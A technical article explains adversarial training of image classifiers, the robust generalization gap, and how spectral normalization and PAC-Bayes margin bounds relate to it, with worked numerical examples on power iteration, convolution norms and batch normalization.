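# Spectral Normalization and the Generalization Gap of Adversarial Training

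## Adversarial training and the gap between training and test robustness

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network, to keep assigning the same label to an input after small deliberate changes. The network learns from copies of the training images that an attack algorithm has altered to cause as much error as it can. Networks trained this way resist attacks far better than ordinary ones, but they often resist them much better on the training images than on new ones. One proposed remedy is spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) combined the two methods and gave a mathematical argument for why the combination should generalize better.

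### Perturbations and the attack radius

An input is a vector x of D numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, with correct label y. An adversarial perturbation is a small vector δ, chosen so that the network misclassifies x + δ. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction increased the loss, the error rate rose to 99%.

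They explain this with a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x, so adding δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the worst δ moves every entry of x by ε against the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size m, the score shifts by εmD, where D is the number of pixels. Each pixel changes only a little, but the total shift grows with D, and even a small image has thousands of pixels.

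Whether a perturbation δ is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length. The attack radius ε is the largest norm an attack may use. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel by up to ε, whereas an ℓ2 attack is limited in its total change across the image but can concentrate that change on a few influential pixels. The same radius therefore allows very different changes in the two norms. Changing all D entries by ε gives an ℓ2 length of ε√D. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, D is 3,072, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8 brightness levels out of 255 permits ℓ2 lengths up to about 1.74 (with pixels scaled from 0 to 1).

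### A minimum over maxima

Ordinary training looks for weights w that minimize the average loss on n examples. Adversarial training puts a maximization inside that average:

```
min over w of  (1/n) Σᵢ  [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of  loss( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; w), yᵢ ) ]
```

Here f(x; w) is the network's vector of scores, one per class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this min-max form to treat attack and defence as one problem, in which the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the two alternate. The training program attacks a batch of examples using the current weights, then takes one gradient step on the loss at the attacked points. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this step is in a descent direction if the functions are smooth and the inner maxima are exact. Neither condition holds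 for the networks people train in practice, so the support comes from experiments, in which Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial training loss fall steadily.

Computing the inner maximum is the hard part. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, common units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Adversarial training therefore relies on approximate attacks, and Farnia and colleagues analysed three of them.

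The fast gradient method takes a single step using g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It treats the loss as linear near x, so the best perturbation of radius ε is ε·sign(g) under the ℓ∞ norm and ε·g/‖g‖₂ under the ℓ2 norm. This perturbation is exactly the worst case for logistic regression, but not for deep networks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed to be fast, not to find the closest adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on an equal mix of clean and one-step adversarial loss, which reduced its error rate on digits perturbed by the same one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with a large radius, networks trained on one-step examples overfit to them and had no resistance to a stronger attack.

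Their stronger attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Farnia and colleagues call PGM. It repeats the gradient step with a smaller step size α and pulls the result back inside the radius whenever it has strayed out:

```
δ ← project( δ + α·sign(g at x + δ) )        (ℓ∞ version)
```

Under the ℓ∞ norm, projecting means clipping each entry of δ to lie between −ε and ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, it means scaling δ down to length ε if it is longer than that. Mądry and colleagues started PGD at a random point within the radius. For a handful of images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points per image, and the runs ended at many distinct maxima with nearly the same loss. They took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better. This is decent evidence, but all the runs could have missed a rare point with much higher loss.

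The third attack, Wasserstein risk minimization or WRM, comes from Sinha and colleagues. It has no hard radius. The attacker pays a price for distance instead:

```
max over δ of  loss( f(x + δ; w), y ) − (λ/2)·‖δ‖²
```

The name refers to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. The penalty corresponds to an attacker whose perturbations are limited on average over the whole data set, so it can move some examples a long way and others very little. If the loss is nearly linear around x, the solution is δ = g/λ, so examples where the loss is steeper move further. By contrast, the fast gradient method moves every example by the full radius.

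The penalty can make the inner problem easy. If the gradient g changes by at most s per unit of distance and λ is larger than s, the penalized loss has a single peak, and plain gradient ascent finds it. But a large λ also keeps the perturbations small, and the smoothness condition excludes ReLU units. For stronger attacks, WRM loses its guarantee and becomes a heuristic like the other two. To compare it with methods that do use a radius, Sinha and colleagues set ε for those methods to the root-mean-square length of the WRM perturbations on the training data.

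### Three differences in accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack of radius ε. It depends heavily on the attack used. For one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it. According to Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, the standard test is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks with no settings to tune.

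It is easy to mix up three differences between accuracies. Take an invented network with these four figures:

| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 85% |
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 50% |

The robust generalization gap, or robust gap, is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data, which is 90 − 50 = 40 points. The clean generalization gap, or clean gap, is the same difference on unperturbed inputs, 99 − 85 = 14 points. The drop from clean to robust accuracy compares two values in the same column, so both come from the same data. This drop is 85 − 50 = 35 points on the test data and 99 − 90 = 9 points on the training data.

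The robust gap and the test-data drop can be similar in size, but they have different causes. If the invented network had also scored 50% under attack on its training data, the robust gap would be zero and the test-data drop would still be 35 points. It would then have failed to learn robustness even on the training data, whereas the invented network learned it there but did not carry it over to test data. Real figures are similar to the invented ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a network that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set fully even under attack. On test data it reached 47% under attack and about 87% without, so the robust gap was about 50 points and the test-data drop about 40. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same procedure gave around 90% robust test accuracy and only a small robust gap. Xiao,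 Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found a robust gap of 51 points on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained network, compared with a clean gap of 9 for an ordinarily trained one.

A method can shrink the robust gap without making a network more robust on new images. Suppose some restriction on the weights lowers the invented network's robust training accuracy from 90% to 60% and leaves its robust test accuracy at 50%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, but only because training accuracy fell. Any claim that a method "closes the gap" therefore needs both robust accuracies beside it.

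Two related quantities are distinct from the gap between training and test robustness. The first is the loss of clean accuracy that accompanies robustness, which is measured by comparing two different models. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust networks with the best ordinary ones and found mean losses of 7.7 to 29.5 points, depending on the benchmark. The second is robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls while robust training loss keeps improving. *Does Order Matter* (2026) treats it as related to poor robust generalization but distinct from it, and *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) places the fall in test accuracy right after a scheduled cut in the learning rate.

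### Margin and robust margin

The theory uses the margin of each example, which is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Accuracy records only whether the margin is positive, meaning that the network's answer is correct. The robust margin is the smallest margin anywhere within radius ε of the example. If a network gives the correct class a score of 3.1 and the runner-up 2.4, the margin is 0.7. If some allowed perturbation changes those scores to 2.6 and 2.8, the robust margin is −0.2 or lower, and the example counts as correct for clean accuracy and wrong for robust accuracy.

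For a two-class linear classifier under ℓ2 attacks of radius ε, the robust margin exactly equals the margin minus ε times the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. Large weights make the scores more sensitive to the input, so an attack of fixed radius reduces the margin more. Deep networks have no such formula, but the same concern about sensitivity motivates limits on the norm of each layer's weights.

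Farnia and colleagues measured the margin at the point a specific attack finds, whereas Xiao and colleagues took the minimum margin over all points within the perturbation radius. The minimum is stricter because a weak attack can stop at a point where the margin is still large.

### What a generalization bound promises

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. In the form that matters here, with a chosen margin threshold γ, it reads:

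```
robust test error  ≤  share of training examples with robust margin ≤ γ  +  penalty
```

The inequality holds for every setting of the weights at once, with a stated probability, say 95%, over the random draw of the training set. It therefore applies to the trained weights, even though training picks them after seeing the data. The penalty shrinks as n or γ grows, but raising γ also puts more training examples below the threshold, which increases the other term.

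The inequality does not directly bound the robust gap, because its training term also counts examples that the network classifies correctly under attack but with only a thin margin. Robust training error leaves these examples out, so the robust gap is at most the penalty plus their share of the training set. A small penalty therefore guarantees little if most training examples have such thin margins.

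A bound is vacuous when its penalty is 1 or more, because no error rate can exceed 100%. For networks on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues computed bounds above 10⁹. The penalty falls with the square root of the number of training examples, so reducing it to 1 with the same weights would take at least 10¹⁸ times as many examples. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds may also be too large for practical use where security is critical. Vacuous bounds are common for deep networks, with or without an attacker, and a large bound is not evidence that the actual gap is large.

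### The argument for spectral normalization

The penalty depends on the weights through a quantity called spectral complexity, Φ. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ multiplies together the squared spectral norms of all the layers, then multiplies the result by a sum over layers of squared Frobenius norm divided by squared spectral norm. In the bound of Xiao and colleagues, leaving aside logarithms and factors that depend only on the network's depth and width, the penalty grows like

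```
(B + ε)·√Φ / (γ·√n)
```

where B is the largest norm of any clean input. The product inside Φ can be enormous. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 contribute a factor of about a million, and ten layers capped at 1 contribute at most 1. This is why Farnia and colleagues proposed capping the spectral norm of every layer during adversarial training. The step from there to a smaller robust gap takes three premises:

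1. Spectral complexity, taken relative to the margin, bounds the robust gap.
2. Spectral normalization lowers spectral complexity at an equal margin.
3. The bound tracks the gap that experimenters measure, so that networks with a lower bound also tend to have a smaller gap.

A theorem can establish the first premise under the assumptions of its proof. The second premise needs the words "at an equal margin" because rescaling a network can lower Φ without changing its robust gap. Halving all the weights in the last layer halves every score, so the network gives the same labels as before on both clean and attacked inputs, and its robust gap stays the same. Φ falls to a quarter of its old value, but the margins also halve, so √Φ/γ and the penalty are unchanged. A cap on spectral norms therefore helps only if the network keeps more of its margin than it would under this kind of rescaling.

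The third premise is empirical, so proving a tighter bound will not settle it. Lowering a bound that is a billion times larger than the gap does not force the gap to shrink. A vacuous bound might still rank networks correctly, with larger values for those that generalize worse. Xiao and colleagues rely on something like this when they suggest that higher spectral complexity after adversarial training "likely contributes" to the larger robust gap. But adversarial training could raise both without one causing the other, in which case reducing spectral complexity would not necessarily reduce the gap.

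## Spectral norms of layers and how normalization limits them

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector called the bias, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. Spectral normalization changes only W. How much it limits the whole network depends on how the layers combine and on whether the program computes the norm of the right matrix.

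### Singular values and two norms

A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. Any matrix W has perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … in the input space and perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, … in the output space such that Wvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values. The largest, σ₁, is the spectral norm, also written σ(W). The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

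The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. A small example will serve for most of this section:

```
W = [ 2  1 ]        WᵀW = [ 4  2 ]
    [ 0  1 ]              [ 2  2 ]
```

The eigenvalues of WᵀW are 3 + √5 and 3 − √5, so W has singular values of about 2.288 and 0.874. W stretches vectors along (0.851, 0.526) by a factor of 2.288 and shrinks perpendicular vectors to 0.874 of their length. Its Frobenius norm is √6, about 2.449.

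### From the layers to the whole network

The Lipschitz constant K of a function is the smallest number such that moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than K·d. For a linear layer K is the spectral norm, since the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1. If one layer stretches a difference by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the pair stretches it by at most 6. For L layers this gives

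```
K(network)  ≤  σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_L)
```

provided that no activation function has a constant above 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, worked out the constants of common activations and found 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1/2 for the softmax, where earlier papers had used 1. Overestimates like these keep the bound valid but make it looser.

With a cap β on every layer, K is at most β^L. Five layers capped at 1.6 can stretch a perturbation by at most 10.5, and five layers capped at 1 cannot stretch it at all. This limits the damage an attack can do to the margin. The margin is a difference between two scores, so it changes by at most √2 times the distance that the score vector moves. Under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε, therefore,

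```
robust margin  ≥  margin − √2 · K · ε
```

This holds at each input separately. Bounding the robust gap also requires a statistical argument, because the gap compares two sets of inputs.

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that the product can be far larger than K even when every factor is the best constant for its layer. One reason is that the layers may stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2 and the product bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so K is 1.

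ReLU is the other reason the bound is loose. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden units can output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Both weight matrices have norm √2, so the bound is 2. Without the ReLUs, the output would be 2x and the bound would be exact. With them, only one unit is active at a time, so the output is x and K is 1. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) describes the general case. Near any input, each ReLU layer acts as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, so the network is locally a single matrix whose norm is at most the product of the layers' norms.

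Residual blocks need a different formula because they add their input to the output of a few layers, and the Lipschitz constants of added functions add up. If the layers inside have constant 1, the block can still have constant 2, and ten such blocks in sequence can reach 1,024. Halving the sum restores a constant of 1. Pooling can also raise the constant, and *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that summing a channel over s positions can stretch a signal by √s.

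### Power iteration

Computing all the singular values of every layer at every training step would be slow. Power iteration finds only the largest. It starts from a random unit vector v and repeats two updates:

```
u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖₂
v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖₂
estimate of σ(W):  u · Wv
```

For the example matrix, starting from v = (1, 0), it gives:

| Round | u | v | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.894, 0.447) | 2.236 |
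| 2 | (0.981, 0.196) | (0.857, 0.514) | 2.287 |
| 3 | (0.974, 0.225) | (0.852, 0.524) | 2.288 |

Each round multiplies v by WᵀW and then rescales it. The multiplication scales the part of v along v₁ by σ₁² = 5.236 and the part along v₂ by σ₂² = 0.764, so the unwanted v₂ part shrinks by a factor of about seven relative to the v₁ part.

Gouk and colleagues note two weaknesses of this method. First, it converges slowly when σ₂ is close to σ₁, although confusing two nearly equal directions barely affects the norm estimate. Second, the estimate never exceeds the true value, so dividing by it can leave the norm above the cap. For example, dividing W by the first-round estimate of 2.236 gives a matrix of norm 1.023 instead of 1. Farnia and colleagues run one round per training step, starting from the vector kept from the previous step. The error usually stays small during training because a single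 gradient step hardly changes W.

### Dividing, clipping and penalizing

There are three ways to reduce a spectral norm, and they treat the other singular values differently. Suppose the cap is 1. Normalization divides the whole matrix by its norm, which turns 2.288 and 0.874 into 1 and 0.382. Clipping lowers only the singular values above the cap, so the result is 1 and 0.874. For W this means subtracting (σ₁ − 1)·u₁v₁ᵀ, which changes the proportions of the entries:

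```
divided:  [ 0.87  0.44 ]        clipped:  [  0.93  0.34 ]
          [ 0     0.44 ]                  [ −0.25  0.84 ]
```

Yoshida and Miyato instead added a penalty to the training loss, (ρ/2)·Σσ(W)², summed over the layers, with ρ setting its strength. Its gradient for one layer is ρσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, so it shrinks only the largest singular value. With ρ = 0.01, as in their experiments, and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of the penalty on its own would lower the largest singular value from 2.288 to 2.286 and leave the singular value of 0.874 unchanged. The norm has no fixed cap and settles where the gradient of the penalty balances the gradient of the rest of the loss. Ordinary weight decay adds a similar penalty on the squared Frobenius norm, so it shrinks every singular value.

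Normalization itself comes in two versions. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, replace W by W/σ(W). They developed this for image generators, which train against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones, and they applied it to that second network. Their rule fixes the norm at exactly 1, so it also enlarges a matrix whose norm is below 1. Farnia and colleagues took a looser rule from Gouk and colleagues:

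```
W_SN = W / max( 1, σ(W)/β )
```

If σ(W) exceeds β, the matrix is scaled down to norm β; otherwise it stays the same. With β = 1.6, the example matrix ends up with singular values of 1.6 and 0.611, while a matrix of norm 0.5 is unchanged. Farnia and colleagues found that this version trained faster on classification tasks.

Researchers disagree about which operation is better. Gouk and colleagues describe the division as a projection onto the closest matrix that satisfies the cap. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, object that scaling the whole spectrum is not a projection and can produce a layer that behaves very differently. Both descriptions can be right, because which matrix is closest depends on the norm used to measure distance. In the spectral norm, the divided and clipped matrices are both 1.288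 from W. In the Frobenius norm, the clipped matrix is closer, at 1.288 against 1.379 for the divided one.

In a ReLU network without biases, dividing any layer's weights by a positive constant rescales the scores but changes no labels, so any robustness benefit has to come from training under the cap. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified examples grow, and Farnia and colleagues note that without a cap the weights can grow without limit during training. With a cap, training can no longer lower the loss just by scaling up the network, and has to find weights that separate the classes better at a limited scale. Clipping, unlike division, changes the relative strength of directions, so it can change labels immediately.

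The two operations also lower spectral complexity Φ by different amounts. For a single layer, Φ is the squared Frobenius norm, which falls from 6 for W to 1.15 after division or 1.76 after clipping. Division's lower Φ is not in itself an advantage, because the margins shrink too.

### Convolutions

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix, but that matrix has far more entries than the layer has weights. For example, a layer that turns a 32×32 colour image into 64 channels of the same size, using 3×3 kernels, has 1,728 weights, and its full matrix has about 200 million entries.

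Yoshida and Miyato avoided this matrix by rearranging the kernel weights into a smaller one, with a row for each output channel, and measuring its norm. Miyato and colleagues did the same. The smaller matrix describes the kernel's effect at a single position, but neighbouring positions overlap, so each input pixel contributes to several outputs.

A 3×3 kernel of ones shows how the norm of the rearranged kernel can differ from the norm of the full convolution. Rearranged as a row of nine ones, the kernel has norm √9 = 3. When the convolution is applied to an image in which every pixel has the same value, each output away from the border is nine times the input. If the image wraps around at its edges, the full convolution has norm exactly 9. More generally, with a k×k kernel that moves one pixel at a time, each pixel enters at most k² sums, so the full norm can be up to k times the norm of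 the rearranged kernel.

Miyato and colleagues acknowledged that the true norm depends on the step size and the treatment of borders, but wrote that it would differ from the norm they computed only by "some predefined K". That cannot be right in general, because the factor also depends on the weights. Both norms are 1 for a 3×3 kernel with a single 1 and eight zeros, which only shifts or copies the image, but they differ by a factor of 3 for the kernel of ones.

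Gouk and colleagues showed how to measure the full norm without building the full matrix. Power iteration never needs W itself, only the products Wv and Wᵀu. For a convolution the first product is the convolution, and the second is the transposed convolution, the operation that carries gradients backwards through the layer during training. Deep-learning libraries provide both. Farnia and colleagues use the same idea:

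```
start with a random v, shaped like the layer's input
repeat:
    u ← conv(v) / ‖conv(v)‖₂
    v ← conv_transpose(u) / ‖conv_transpose(u)‖₂
estimate of the norm:  u · conv(v)
```

This automatically accounts for stride and padding, but each iteration needs two convolutions, which take more computation than multiplying by the small reshaped kernel matrix.

Farnia and colleagues compared the two measurements on a version of the image classifier AlexNet with two convolutional layers, trained against PGD on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 1.60. Under their own method, both convolutional layers ended with a norm of 1.60. Under the method of Miyato and colleagues, the rearranged kernels had norm 1.60, but the layers themselves had norms of 7.72 and 7.45. Together the two layers could contribute a factor of 57.5 to the Lipschitz bound instead of 2.56. Φ contains the square of this factor, so it could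 be about 500 times larger than if the layers met the cap. An experiment that normalizes rearranged kernels is therefore a poor test of the effect of a 1.60 cap.

An exact formula also exists for convolutions that wrap around at the edges and move one pixel at a time. A Fourier transform splits such a convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency, and the largest norm among these matrices is the norm of the layer. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) uses this formula unless the transform takes too much computation, in which case it uses five rounds of power iteration. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured the error of such formulas on convolutions that handle edges differently and found that it grows sharply with the number of channels.

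Clipping a convolution's singular values at a cap is harder than dividing them all by one number, because a kernel has too few weights to set each singular value separately. For example, a 1×1 kernel with a single channel multiplies the whole image by one number, so all its singular values are equal and lowering one lowers them all. A method that first computes the clipped spectrum may therefore find no kernel that matches it. FastClip, by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, adjusts the kernel directly. It finds the direction v₁ that the layer stretches most and takes gradient steps on the kernel until the norm of the output for v₁ has shrunk to the cap. It then looks for the next direction that the layer stretches beyond the cap. It repeats this process every 100 training steps.

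### Batch normalization

Many image networks follow each convolution with batch normalization, which rescales each channel using its mean and variance over a batch of examples:

```
output = a · (z − mean) / √variance + b
```

Here z is the output of the convolution, and a and b are learned. After training, the network uses stored averages for the mean and variance, so the step becomes a fixed linear map. Gouk and colleagues give its spectral norm as the largest value of |a|/√variance over the channels.

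Batch normalization can undo the cap completely. Suppose spectral normalization divides a convolution by 2. The convolution's outputs halve, so their standard deviation halves, and batch normalization then divides by a number half as large. The final output is unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programs add to avoid division by zero. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the related point that batch normalization has a large derivative only where the variance is small, and shrinking the convolution can make the variance small.

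Batch normalization does not cancel the clipping of a convolution as exactly, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues saw a similar effect. In a two-layer network for handwritten digits, the lower they set the convolution's clipping value, the larger the norm of the batch normalization became, so the norm of the two together fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18, a common residual network, some pairs of convolution and batch normalization had norms far above 1 even though every convolution was clipped to 1.

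In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved that, in the worst case, the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalization can grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight matrix has spectral norm 1 and there are no nonlinear activations. Their proof compares a batch in which some columns of the data matrix are combinations of the others with a nearly identical batch in which a tiny perturbation has broken this dependence. Normalization magnifies the difference layer after layer. The theorem proves that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. It also applies only to batch normalization that recomputes its statistics from the input, whereas networks normally use stored averages after training. With stored averages, the fixed formula above applies, and the norm of each layer can at least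 be measured.

One remedy is to cap the norm of the batch normalization layer as well. Gouk and colleagues apply their division rule to it separately, using a running average of the variance. The product of the two layers' norms is a valid bound on the norm of the layers combined, but it can be much larger, so this method may restrict the network more than necessary. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that the method hindered training.

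They proposed clipping the convolution and batch normalization as a pair instead. When batch normalization uses stored statistics, the two layers form a single linear map, and power iteration can measure its norm. Their variant, FastClip-concat, clips the convolution to the target norm and also applies the clipping procedure to the pair, but doesn't clip the batch normalization separately. In a ResNet-18, the convolutions reached a norm of 1 and the pairs approached it, while the norms of some batch normalization layers rose to about ten times the target. The pairs converged more slowly because stable clipping needed smaller steps. The network had 94.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.6% when the batch normalization was clipped separately, though neither network had adversarial training.

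The simplest remedy is to leave out batch normalization, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) did in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* when studying how the clipping value affects robustness. However, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues could not train DLA, a more complex network, without it under default settings. Farnia and colleagues also left it out of their main experiments, so batch normalization could not compensate for the cap there. Their results may not carry over to networks with capped convolutions followed by ordinary batch normalization.

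## Margin bounds for adversarially trained networks from weight perturbation

The first premise of the case for spectral normalization is that spectral complexity Φ, relative to the margin, limits the robust gap. The proof starts from a bound for ordinary training in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017), which derives it by adding random noise to the weights. If a network gives the same answers with noisy weights, its performance does not depend on their exact values, which limits how much it can have overfit the training sample. One step of this proof fails under adversarial attack. Farnia and colleagues repaired it with an extra assumption, and Xiao and colleagues later did so without one.

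### The PAC-Bayes inequality

PAC-Bayes theory deals with networks whose weights are random. Take trained weights w and add noise u to them. Choose a second distribution over weights, called the prior, without looking at the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the distribution of w + u is from the prior. David McAllester's theorem then says that, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of n training examples, every w satisfies

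```
average test error of w + u  ≤  average training error of w + u
                                + 2·√( 2·(KL + ln(2n/η)) / (n − 1) )
```

where the averages are over the noise. This is a statement about noisy networks, and the network in use has no noise. Neyshabur and colleagues get back to w by way of the margin.

Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise moves every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Discard the noise draws that move some score further. With the remaining draws, the difference between two scores moves by less than γ/2. If w misclassifies a test input, its margin there is at most 0, so the noisy network's margin is at most γ/2. Likewise, if the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, then w has a margin of at most γ on it. Applying McAllester's theorem to the event "margin at most γ/2" therefore gives

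```
test error of w  ≤  share of training examples with margin ≤ γ
                    + 4·√( (KL + ln(6n/η)) / (n − 1) )
```

The constants are larger than before because discarding draws can raise the divergence from KL to as much as 2(KL + 1).

More noise lowers the KL divergence between the distribution of w + u and the prior, but it also changes the scores more. The goal of the rest of the proof is to find the largest noise that keeps the change in scores within γ/4.

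### How far noise moves the scores

Let Uᵢ be the noise in layer i, and suppose that its spectral norm is at most σ(Wᵢ)/L, where L is the number of layers. Let Δᵢ be the distance between the noisy and the original signal after layer i. The next layer stretches this distance by at most σ(Wᵢ₊₁) + σ(Uᵢ₊₁). Its own noise also adds a new difference, which is at most σ(Uᵢ₊₁) times the length of the original signal. ReLU increases neither. So

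```
Δᵢ₊₁  ≤  (1 + 1/L)·σ(Wᵢ₊₁)·Δᵢ  +  σ(Uᵢ₊₁)·B·σ(W₁)···σ(Wᵢ)
```

Write S for the product of all the spectral norms. After L layers the factors of 1 + 1/L multiply to less than e, about 2.718, which gives

```
change in the scores  ≤  e·B·S·( σ(U₁)/σ(W₁) + … + σ(U_L)/σ(W_L) )
```

For example, for three layers with spectral norm 2, inputs of length at most 1, and noise of norm 0.02 in each layer, the bound on the change in output is e × 8 × 0.03, or about 0.65. If the layers were linear and all stretched the same direction, the change would be 2.02³ − 2³, or about 0.24, so most of the slack in this case comes from the factor e.

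### The noise size and the KL term

For any positive c, ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z), so multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing another's by c does not change the output of a ReLU network without biases. It also does not change S or any layer's ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm. The proof can therefore assume that every layer has the same spectral norm b, with b^L = S. *S2O* (2026), a later work on adversarial training with second-order statistics of the weights, uses the same rebalancing in its robust bound.

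Now give every weight independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ. For a layer of width h, the chance that the noise matrix has a norm above t is at most 2h·exp(−t²/(2hτ²)). With probability at least 1/2, the norms in all L layers therefore stay below τ·√(2h·ln(4Lh)). Putting this into the bound on the scores shows that they move by at most γ/4 if

```
τ  =  γ / ( 42·L·B·b^(L−1)·√(h·ln(4Lh)) )
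```

The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same standard deviation. For two such Gaussians, KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2τ², which here means the sum of the squared Frobenius norms divided by 2τ²:

```
KL  ≤  ( ‖W₁‖²_F + … + ‖W_L‖²_F ) / (2τ²)
    =  882·B²·L²·h·ln(4Lh)·Φ / γ²
```

The squared product of spectral norms in Φ comes from the noise, which has to shrink as S grows, and the Frobenius norms come from the distance from the prior.

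There is one gap left to close. The prior must not depend on the training data, but τ depends on b, which comes from the trained weights. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore prove the bound for each value on a fixed grid and apply it at the grid point closest to b. The mismatch between b and the grid point is why the constant in τ is 42 and not about 15. Only a limited range of b needs covering. If B·b^L is below γ/2, all scores are so small that every training example has a margin below γ, and the bound is trivially true. If B·b^L is above γ√n/2, the penalty is more than 1. The grid needs about L·n^(1/(2L)) points, and allowing for all of them adds only to the logarithm. The result, up to constants, is

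```
test error  ≤  share of training examples with margin ≤ γ
               + √( ( B²·L²·h·ln(Lh)·Φ/γ²  +  ln(Ln/η) ) / n )
```

This is √(B²L²h·ln(Lh)·Φ/(γ²n)) plus a small logarithmic term. Neyshabur and colleagues also divide that logarithmic term by γ² in their theorem, but their derivation does not produce this division because only the KL term contains γ.

The omitted constants are large. Suppose the three layers above have 100 × 100 weights each, with spectral norm 2 and squared Frobenius norm 40, and let B = γ = 1. The formula allows noise of about 0.000075 per weight, compared with a typical weight of about 0.063. With 50,000 training examples, the penalty is about 1,860, so the bound is vacuous.

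Counting parameters gives a smaller penalty for this network. The VC dimension V is the largest number of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, V is about L²h², apart from logarithms, and the penalty is about √(V/n). In the example, V is about 90,000, compared with 1,728,000 for the matching term B²L²hΦ/γ². Neyshabur and colleagues worked out that even in the best case, where B·S is about as small as γ, their bound is smaller only if each layer's squared Frobenius norm is well below h/L times its squared spectral norm. The example layers meet this condition, with a ratio of 10 against a threshold of 33, but B·S is eight times γ. Unstructured random weight matrices do not meet it, so Neyshabur and colleagues expect an improvement only for weights with special structure, such as reduced rank.

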